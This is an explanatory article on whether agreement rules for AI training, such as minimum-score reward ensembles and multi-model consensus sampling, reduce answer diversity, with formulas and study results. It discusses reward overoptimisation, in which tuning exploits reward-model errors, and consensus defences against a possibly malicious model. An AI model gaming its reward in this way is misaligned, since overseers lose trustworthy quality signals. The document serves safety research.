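# Does agreement-based conservatism make aligned models blander and less diverse?

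## What agreement rules are and how blandness can be measured

An agreement rule requires an AI system's output, during training or use, to have support from more than one source. The sources may be scoring models, language models, repeated attempts by one model, or people. AI safety researchers use such rules because any single source can be mistaken, biased or compromised, and a fault in one is less likely to appear in all the others. A common worry is that independent sources mostly agree on ordinary outputs, so a model that needs their agreement becomes dull, evasive or conventional.

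### Language models and preference tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the complete answer. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, and the reply a user sees is one draw from it.

A model trained on large collections of text imitates that text, including its errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should know about but should not repeat in half of its answers. Preference tuning then trains the model towards answers that people, or a model of people, prefer. In the usual version, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons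 to fit a reward model, which gives any answer y a numerical score r(y). They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

Pushing the score up without restraint causes two problems. The first is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. This can happen because the reward model is only an estimate. The second is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many good ones exist. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a perfect reward model would not prevent collapse, because if one answer scores highest, the model that maximises the expected score gives that answer every time.

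The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the reference model, which is the model before preference tuning. Write p₀(y) for the reference probability of an answer and p(y) for its probability after tuning. Training then maximises

average of r(y) under p − β × KL(p ‖ p₀), where KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)].

The number β (beta) sets the price of departing from the reference model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

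p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in a few lines, takes the derivative of the objective with respect to each p(y), subject to the probabilities summing to one, and sets it to zero. This gives log p(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

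Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another shows that a lead of β points in score multiplies an answer's odds by e, about 2.7. With β = 3, this takes a three-point lead, while with β = 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by 7.4. A small β therefore concentrates the model on the highest-scoring answers. A large β preserves the reference model's variety but also its faults, so developers cannot simply raise β until the answers are varied enough, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that the effect on performance depends on the task. With β at 0.3, a small model kept nearly all of its variety on a task called PantryPlan and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same setting lowered that success rate to 20.7%,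 compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearses solutions found earlier in training.

The formula's target distribution can itself be narrow. It tends to concentrate when β is low or when several answers earn exactly the same reward, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows. When two answers earn the same reward, the rewards cancel in the formula, so an answer that was nine times as likely as the other before tuning is still nine times as likely afterwards. Real training may also miss the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the model cannot represent the target exactly, a small β favours a substitute that puts almost all the probability on one valid answer.

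### Rules for combining several judgements

A reward ensemble is a set of reward models with a rule that combines their scores into one. Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt. The generic answer gets 6 from all three, and the distinctive one gets 9, 9 and 3. Both answers have the same reference probability, and β is 3.

| Rule | Combined score of an answer | Generic (6, 6, 6) | Distinctive (9, 9, 3) | Chance of the distinctive answer |
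|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k | 6 | 7 | 58% |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₖ) | 6 | 3 | 27% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | mean − λ × variance, here with λ = 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 27% |
| Median | middle score | 6 | 9 | 73% |
| Quorum of q | q-th largest score, here with q = 2 | 6 | 9 | 73% |
| Majority | number of judges who rank it first | 1 vote | 2 votes | wins outright |

The distinctive answer has the higher mean score, 7 to 6. At β = 3, that one-point lead multiplies its odds by exp(1/3), or 1.40, which gives it a probability of 1.40/2.40, or 58%. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, do not regard the mean as conservative, because a single judge that overrates a bad answer still raises the average, and tuning can exploit the error. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one judge does not overrate the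 answer. In this example, the distinctive answer has the lower minimum score, 3 to 6, and its probability falls to 27%. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still takes the minimum over an ensemble of reward estimates.

The scores 9, 9 and 3 have a variance of 8, so any λ above one eighth puts the generic answer ahead. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtract the standard deviation instead. This milder penalty would leave the distinctive answer with 4.2 points and a 35% chance. The minimum and both penalties are forms of pessimistic aggregation, which means that an answer scores lower when the sources disagree about it.

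A quorum requires support from a set number of sources, q, instead of all of them. Setting q equal to the number of judges gives the same result as the minimum, and with three judges a quorum of two is the same as the median. Majority voting counts only first choices. With many candidates the winner may have far less than half the votes, as in *Better Supervision Is Nearby* (2026), where 25 specialist models each vote for the next token. The distinctive answer survives the median, the quorum and the vote because none of them lets a single dissenter veto it.

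The veto also depends on the judges' scores sharing a common zero. Human comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt changes none of its preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the optimal tuned model unchanged. Adding 10 to both of the third judge's scores in the example gives the generic answer 6, 6 and 16 and the distinctive one 9, 9 and 13. Under the minimum, the distinctive answer now wins by 9 to 6, although no judge's preferences have changed. The one-point gap between the means stays the same. A minimum over separately trained judges therefore has no clear meaning unless something aligns their zero points, so Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training of their reward models that pulls the scores towards a common zero.

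### What has to agree

In the example, the judges are several estimates of one reward. Coste and colleagues build such an ensemble by training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Because the judges all estimate the same quantity, disagreement about an answer means at least one estimate is wrong, which makes the answer suspect.

Other methods seek agreement between whole language models by comparing the probabilities they give to an output. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) scores each next token by the smallest probability that any model gives it, or by the q-th largest for a quorum of q models, and then rescales the scores to add up to one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) discusses the median of the probabilities that several models give to a complete answer. How much agreement such rules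 can find depends on the models' overlap, Σ min pᵢ(y), which is the total probability they share. The overlap is 1 when their probabilities are identical and 0 when no answer is possible under all of them. Two models can share an idea and still have little overlap if they word it differently. If the models don't agree enough, the procedure may abstain, returning no answer.

Agreement can be measured between repeated samples from a single model. Majority-vote training rewards the model for giving the most common answer among its own samples, so it needs no answer key. But the model can raise its agreement with itself by always giving the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) treats this collapse as the method's central risk and hides the answer from parts of the training signal to prevent it.

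People can disagree without any of them being wrong. If one group enjoys a joke and another finds it tiresome, there is no true score that both are estimating, and the low rating is information about the group that gave it. A max-min objective accounts for such differences by choosing the model that does best for whichever group it serves worst. A reward ensemble can use the same minimum to guard against faulty estimates, but here it guards against neglecting a group.

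### Three meanings of "blander"

Someone who calls a model bland may mean that its content is generic, that it hedges or declines to answer, or that it no longer gives the answers a minority would have preferred. These properties don't always occur together. For example, a model can write clichés without hedging, or abstain on half of all questions and still give vivid answers to the rest.

Generic content shows up in a single answer as a lack of detail. The simplest measure is the density of specifics, which *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) calculates by dividing the number of names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times by the number of words. Eisenstein and colleagues use a cruder measure, the share of summaries that contain numerical values. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) measures specificity separately from length, because a description can be long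 and empty. Counts of names also miss replies that would fit any question equally well. *Interaction Theater* (2026) detects these by turning texts into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, measuring how close a comment is to the post it answers, and subtracting its average closeness to random posts. A low score on any of these measures is not always a defect. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that deliberately replaces uncertain details with vaguer statements to improve reliability.

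Other measures apply to a set of answers to the same prompt. Entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. In the three-judge example, where two answers allow at most 1 bit, entropy is 0.98 bits under the mean and 0.84 under the minimum. Long texts rarely repeat word for word, so researchers often group samples by meaning before counting them. The distinct score in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) is the number of such groups divided by the number of samples. Researchers can also average the similarity between pairs of samples, or compute the Vendi score, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) explains as the effective number of different responses. It is close to 1 when all the responses are nearly identical.

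Older measures such as Distinct-N and Self-BLEU look at repeated words and phrases, so a model could do well on them by paraphrasing one idea ten times. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), entropy over ideas correlated at only −0.44 with the average similarity between GPT-4o's answers to one set of problems, so a study's choice of measure can affect its verdict. A model can also easily produce variety by writing badly. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) warn that greater diversity may reduce clarity, and recommend always pairing diversity measures with others.

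An excellent answer can also come from a very narrow set. A model that writes the same superb short story for everyone who asks will win most comparisons against a model that writes a different, slightly weaker story each time. Lanchantin and colleagues note that accuracy and win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge rates one model's answer above another's, can reach their best values even if a model always gives the same response. No individual reader would notice anything wrong, but somebody who wants ten ideas loses out, as does a population of users who all receive the same one. A narrow set is desirable when a question has one right answer, as a sum does.

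Hedging and abstention need their own measures. *Jagged Judges* (2026) defines hedging as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats that qualify a position. It has a language model grade hedging from 1 to 5 and grades refusal separately. This separation matters because *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no hedging in the refusals of any of 16 models. Abstention rates can also mislead. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 3.5 abstained 88% of the time under an intervention that pushed models towards abstaining, but in most of those cases it also attempted an answer. Of its 180 mixed responses, 173 rejected a premise of the question, which is not really evasive.

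When an agreement rule abstains, the surrounding procedure withholds the answer, and the models' text may not hedge at all. Evaluators therefore have to report right, wrong and missing answers side by side. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports all three for majority votes among several models. On the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, groups of models chosen to be unlike one another gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 questions than groups of similar ability, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered.

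A minority-preferred answer is one that a smaller group of people prefers and the larger group does not. An overall average can hide the loss of such answers, so the natural measure is a separate win rate for each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares two training methods this way on data where the minority makes up 5% of the population. The minority's win rate was 4.9% with one method and 25.3% with the other, a difference that would change the whole population's win rate by about one point. Answers with majority support can also be lost. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that on 79% of prompts, keeping only the winning response would discard at least one other that had met the same majority threshold.

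### Reasons to expect blandness, and reasons to doubt it

Agreement rules might make models blander because judges have seen many ordinary answers and few unusual ones. Their scores should therefore disagree most on unusual answers, and a rule that penalizes disagreement will penalize those answers whether or not they are good. Some methods penalize unusual answers by design. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty meant to be small for responses typical of the model and large for atypical ones. The reference model adds to the effect when it already favors generic answers. If the generic answer in the three-judge example starts with a probability of 80% instead of 50%, the distinctive one ends at 26% under the mean and at 8% under the minimum. The loss is more direct when the rule compares whole models, because a brilliant answer that only one model would produce has no overlap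 with the others' outputs. Kalai and colleagues accept that their approach may discard unique or superior outputs, and call this loss inherent, since "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one".

However, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging and majority voting both suppress minority viewpoints, whereas a minimum over groups lets the worst-served group's score decide. *When More Words Say Less* finds that people prefer more specific answers, so a concrete and correct answer may be the one that no judge marks down. Pessimism can also reduce sameness by removing errors, such as tuning that exploits one judge's tendency to overrate a stock format. In some cases, the minimum spreads probability more evenly between answers than the mean does. If the third judge had given the distinctive answer 6 instead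 of 3, that answer would have had a 66% chance under the mean, and both answers would have had a 50% chance under the minimum.

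## How much diversity ordinary preference tuning removes

Preference tuning usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, even when a single reward model supplies all the scores. A study of an agreement rule has to account for this loss of variety before attributing any blandness to the rule. In 2022 Korbak and colleagues reported that a model trained only to maximise a reward writes less fluent and less varied text. Robert Kirk and colleagues later studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the original form of preference tuning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk's team found less variety in summaries, both within one prompt and across prompts, but no meaningful difference in instruction following.

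### Which stage of training removes the variety

Developers rarely use preference tuning alone. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the loss of diversity at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of openly released models. It tested 13 versions with about 7 billion parameters each, all descended from one base model.

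The versions belong to three lineages. Think models learned from about 2.3 million step-by-step solutions written by two other models, then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their example answers came from more sources and left out the written reasoning. RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. For preference tuning, the Olmo developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

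Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, fiction and contested topics. They measured the variety of word sequences, the average distance in meaning between answers, how much answers contradicted one another, and the Vendi score. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's.

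| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think models lost most of their variety before they saw any preference data, which left little for preference tuning to remove. Instruct models still had variety to lose, and preference tuning removed 23 points of it. Comparing the two lineages doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the Instruct lineage started from the Think model, whose variety had already collapsed. Its supervised stage recovered 24 points, some of which may come from retraining a collapsed model on anything new. RL-Zero models stayed varied partly because training had changed them little. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, close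 to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%.

Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. In fiction, the tuned models told more similar stories in more varied wording. Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model acting as judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

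Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself make their answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so the model had to answer at once. The answers stayed about as uniform as before. The largest gain was in fiction, where the distance in meaning between answers rose by 0.046. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it rose by 0.025, compared with a total loss of 0.153. Accuracy fell by 18% on the school mathematics problems and by 32% on geometry. The uniformity therefore seems to come from what the models learned, although the test covers only final answers and puts the models in a situation they were not trained for.

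Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers compared the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, about 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. The same fall in overall diversity can therefore mean that a model lost good answers on one task and stopped making errors on another.

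### Models that vary too much

A base model is a convenient baseline, but it may be more varied than people are. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare models with people, using the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no, two people's answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model answers yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by the human one, which is about 1.6 here. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's.

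The researchers gave three large opinion surveys to four small instruction-following models and asked each model to answer as a member of various demographic groups. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closer to the human level. On programming problems, where the ratio compares the structure of programs, the medians were between 0.74 and 1.64. Both Qwen models varied more than human programmers, and both Gemma models varied less. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from errors, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

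Fine-tuning on human answers corrected both kinds of error. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every combination of model and survey had a median ratio within 10% of 1, and the programming ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. Training on less data could make the ratio worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered. A theorem in the paper explains the eventual improvement. The human and model matching probabilities differ by at most the square root of KL(human ‖ model), so if training reduces that divergence to 0.01, they differ by at most 0.1.

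This result is compatible with the losses in Olmo 3. Imitating varied human answers trains a model to reproduce their variety, whereas preference tuning trains it to produce the answers with the highest scores. Collecting more comparisons only identifies those answers more precisely.

### Similar answers from different models

Different models can also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers from each model to each question. In 79% of cases, the average similarity in meaning between one model's answers to a question was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Models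 this similar may lose little variety when a rule requires them to agree, but they may also share more of their mistakes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, so comparing them with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of 0.11, makes 0.8 look more extreme than it is. Using answers from the original study, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between same-prompt answers with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

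The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from the original study's models and found the river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were still mostly alike. Neither study measured how often people choose the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Changing the instructions can vary the answers somewhat. In tests of 15 newer models on 12 topics, the most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The number of different ideas did not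 rise significantly.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people assessing each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The automated scores followed average human ratings less closely where people disagreed, and also where answers were similar in quality. Part of this drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when answers differ little in quality, and an average of divided opinions is a noisier target. Still, the result suggests that reward models are less dependable on answers that divide people. A pessimistic ensemble would penalise those answers only if its reward models also disagreed with one another about them, and this result doesn't show whether they do.

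### Whether a tuned model can still take another view

A model could favour one perspective by default and still express others on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether tuning damages this ability. The researchers trained each copy of a model towards one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism to collectivism, on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and reinforcement learning from human feedback on Llama-3.1.

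With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With further training by any of the three methods, they increasingly gave the trained answer even when told to answer from the opposite perspective. A weaker KL penalty made this worse in both methods that use one. When the models could answer in their own words, they remained able to argue for the other side through more of the training, but that ability eventually declined too.

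Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. More often, the models could no longer tell which of two answers matched a described perspective. Dierking and colleagues then gave the Llama models a little extra training on such recognition questions. The models' success at both recognising and adopting the opposite view rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers stayed mostly the same. Some of the gain may have come from the similar wording of the recognition questions and the steering instructions. The original training was also deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what strong pressure can do to a model, but not how much steerability deployed models have lost.

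### Why the training objective favours a few answers

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual objective is best met by narrow outputs, so even a perfect training run would produce them. According to the paper, each training step reduces the KL divergence between the current model and p*, the best possible solution under a KL penalty. More computing power or a better algorithm can therefore only bring the model closer to p*, which makes the model narrower if p* is narrow. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

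To find the shape of p*, the authors compare two answers:

log [p*(y₁) / p*(y₂)] = log [p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β.

The first term on the right is y₁'s lead under the reference model, and the second is the lead it gains from the reward. Suppose both answers start out equally likely. At β = 0.001, a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the better answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. The other answer effectively disappears, even though it was nearly as good. If the rewards are equal, only the first term remains, whatever the value of β.

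A rarer answer may also earn a higher reward, in which case β determines which answer is more likely. In the paper's example, a familiar answer earns 0.75 and has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer one earns 1.0 and has a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.13, and the rarer answer is more likely when β is lower. Some developers reverse the KL penalty and use KL(p₀ ‖ p), hoping to cover more answers. This changes the formula for the optimum, but GX-Chen and colleagues find that the resulting distribution still tends to concentrate under common settings.

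*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum as GX-Chen and colleagues but reaches the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because it defines collapse differently. By its definition, a model avoids collapse if every answer keeps a probability above zero, even one as small as 10⁻⁴³. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-scoring answer to have a high probability, which is much closer to what a user would notice.

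Their argument describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real training often stops well short of that. Olmo's RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety even though they trained with no KL penalty and so had nothing in their objective to protect it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives a competing account of the mechanism. It attributes the problem to maximising average reward itself and regards weak regularisation and insufficient exploration as incomplete explanations.

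### Biased comparisons and narrow examples

The human comparisons used to train the reward model may themselves favour ordinary answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to prefer answers that a base model considers likely, even among answers matched for correctness. If the reward includes a familiarity bonus of a × log p₀(y), the optimal policy raises each reference probability to the power 1 + a/β before rescaling. When a equals β, an answer that was nine times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. A more accurate reward model would reproduce the bias more faithfully. Reward models trained on the same comparisons would all share it, so an ensemble could agree in preferring familiar answers, with no disagreement to reveal the bias.

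The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning can be narrow too. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of stories written by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. A language model labelled eight features of each story, including its genre, location and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once helped but did not close the gap.

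Released models have usually gone through several kinds of training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the examples. The researchers' own fine-tuning runs give more direct evidence. Models that fitted the example answers more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding examples reduced variety further. Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples brought variety closer to the human level, but their examples came from a varied human population. A model that fits its examples well takes on their variety, whether that is wide or narrow. In Olmo's Think lineage, where two models wrote all the examples, narrow data is a more likely cause than annotators' tastes, because most of the loss came before preference tuning. Biased comparisons and the objective itself could explain more of the loss in Instruct, which lost 23 points during preference tuning.

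### Training methods that keep more variety

Several methods are designed to make good but uncommon answers more likely. Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes the pairs used in DPO. It samples many answers to a prompt, scores them, and prefers the most unusual of the high-scoring answers over the most typical of the low-scoring ones. When asked to invent people, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of them Astrid. On the same task, the new method produced up to 45.6% more variety in names, birthplaces and jobs than ordinary DPO. In a story task, variety rose by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

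GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method picks z, the high-scoring answer with the highest probability under the reference model p₀, and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward r(z) + β log [p₀(z) / p₀(y)]. With this reward, p₀(y) cancels in the formula for the optimum, so all the answers above the threshold become equally likely. In one test, a model had to choose randomly between 1 and 2. All but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed to a single number, while many runs with the new reward kept a nearly even split. The evidence from creative questions is weaker. The model gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer before tuning, 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary tuning and 4.6 with the better version of their method, with a standard error of about 0.25. The distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with every tuning method, including theirs.

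*Forty Shades of Blue* gives the model a numbered role and rewards answers that differ from those of the other roles, if they pass a quality check. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the tuned model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Its answers also differed more in meaning than those from the strongest version of Diverse Preference Optimization (0.482 against 0.274), and its average accuracy on general tests was 7 points higher. A user who wants one answer can leave out the role.

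Springer and colleagues intervene earlier in training. They label pretraining documents with their topics and other features, then fine-tune the model's answers without directly training its choice of labels. On stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter tuned model and its base model. Dierking and colleagues' method lets a developer set the mix of perspectives a model should express and penalises the model for departing from it, though they have tried this in only two settings.

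### What a test of an agreement rule must hold fixed

To show that an agreement rule makes a model blander, a study needs a comparison model trained the same way but without the rule. Both models must start from the same checkpoint and use the same example answers and preference comparisons. In Olmo 3, the same type of preference tuning removed 4 points of diversity from one lineage and 23 from another. Without a matched comparison, researchers could easily attribute such a difference to a rule.

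Comparing rules at the same β is not enough, because the optimum depends on r/β and a rule that stretches or compresses the scores has the same effect as a change in β. In the three-judge example, the distinctive answer has a 58% chance under the mean. If a rule doubled both answers' scores, that chance would rise to 66%, even though the judges' order of preference stayed the same. Researchers can account for this by testing each rule at several values of β and comparing models that have moved equally far from the reference model. For a reward ensemble, they should also test the plain mean of the same reward models. A minimum over five models differs from a single model in both the number of judges and how it treats disagreement, and the mean is needed to separate these two effects.

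The prompts, sampling settings and length limits must also match, since rewording a prompt can change measured diversity. Researchers should measure variety among good answers as well as among all answers, because a rule that removes only errors also lowers total variety. Human answers to the same prompts would show whether the comparison model was already too uniform or too varied. Researchers also need prompts that ask for particular perspectives, not only neutral ones, since a rule could leave a model's default answers unchanged and still weaken its ability to give others. Each rule needs several training runs. On the task of choosing between 1 and 2, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed, and a study with only that run would have found no loss of diversity.

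## Reward ensembles that score by the lowest or least disputed estimate

Researchers introduced pessimistic rules for reward ensembles to reduce overoptimisation, so their experiments mostly measure quality rather than variety. Most later work builds on two 2023 studies, one by Coste and colleagues and one by Eisenstein and colleagues. The models in both studies are small by current standards, but the results are still relevant to whether pessimism makes answers blander.

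### Building and using an ensemble

Reward models trained identically would give the same scores, so developers have to make the members of an ensemble differ. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving built an early ensemble for language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer to output a score, and trained each copy on a different random selection of about half the comparisons. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the results were negative, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

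Developers can use the combined score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers train the model to produce answers with higher scores. Although best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged, it still moves the outputs away from the reference model's distribution, by a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, whichever rule combines the scores. For n = 12,500, this is about 8.4.

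### Five reward models and a simulated truth

Overoptimisation is hard to observe with human annotators, because they would have to keep rating new answers throughout tuning. Following Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues instead treated the preferences of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones. They used this "gold" model to pick the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these choices, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and used them to guide a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. In a second version, they reversed a random 25% of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement among annotators.

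They compared scoring answers by the ensemble's mean, its minimum (which they call worst-case optimisation) and its mean minus λ times the variance. When used to choose the best of 12,500 answers, all three rules achieved higher gold scores than single reward models did on average. The gain was up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the gold score's arbitrary zero point, so win rates better show the size of the effect. With noisy labels, the answer chosen using the mean had a higher gold score than the one chosen using a single reward model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

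Most of the advantage in best-of-n selection therefore came from having five reward models, and little from how the rule treated disagreement. In the noisy version, however, the mean overoptimised while the two pessimistic rules did not. Pessimism made more difference in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the variance penalty won 63.1% of comparisons with single reward models, and the mean won 56.2%.

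Reinforcement learning with noisy labels also increased the variance among the five scores, by a factor of about 2.5 when the language model was trained on their mean but by only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. The penalty kept the language model to answers on which the reward models agreed. If reward models disagree most about unusual answers, the penalty could make a language model blander, but Coste and colleagues did not examine which kinds of answers caused the disagreement.

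### Whether pessimism permits a lighter KL penalty

A strong KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, including its tendency to give generic answers. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered performance. With the minimum or the variance penalty, β = 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of performance. A defender of pessimism could therefore argue that it makes models less bland overall, because it lets developers use a weaker KL penalty.

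This comparison is about the penalty needed to eliminate overoptimisation, which may not be the one a developer would choose. Coste and colleagues also looked for the penalty that gave each method its best final gold score. With noisy labels, it was 0.01 for both pessimistic rules and for single reward models, so pessimism would not have let a developer who cared only about the final score use a smaller penalty.

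In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) remove the KL penalty and use one reward model instead of an ensemble. The reward model picks the best of n answers, and the researchers then train it to score its own picks lower relative to reference answers while still predicting the human comparisons. After many repetitions, an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the win rate of best-of-n selection against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty then produced a model that had moved far from the reference data and generally matched or outperformed leading methods.

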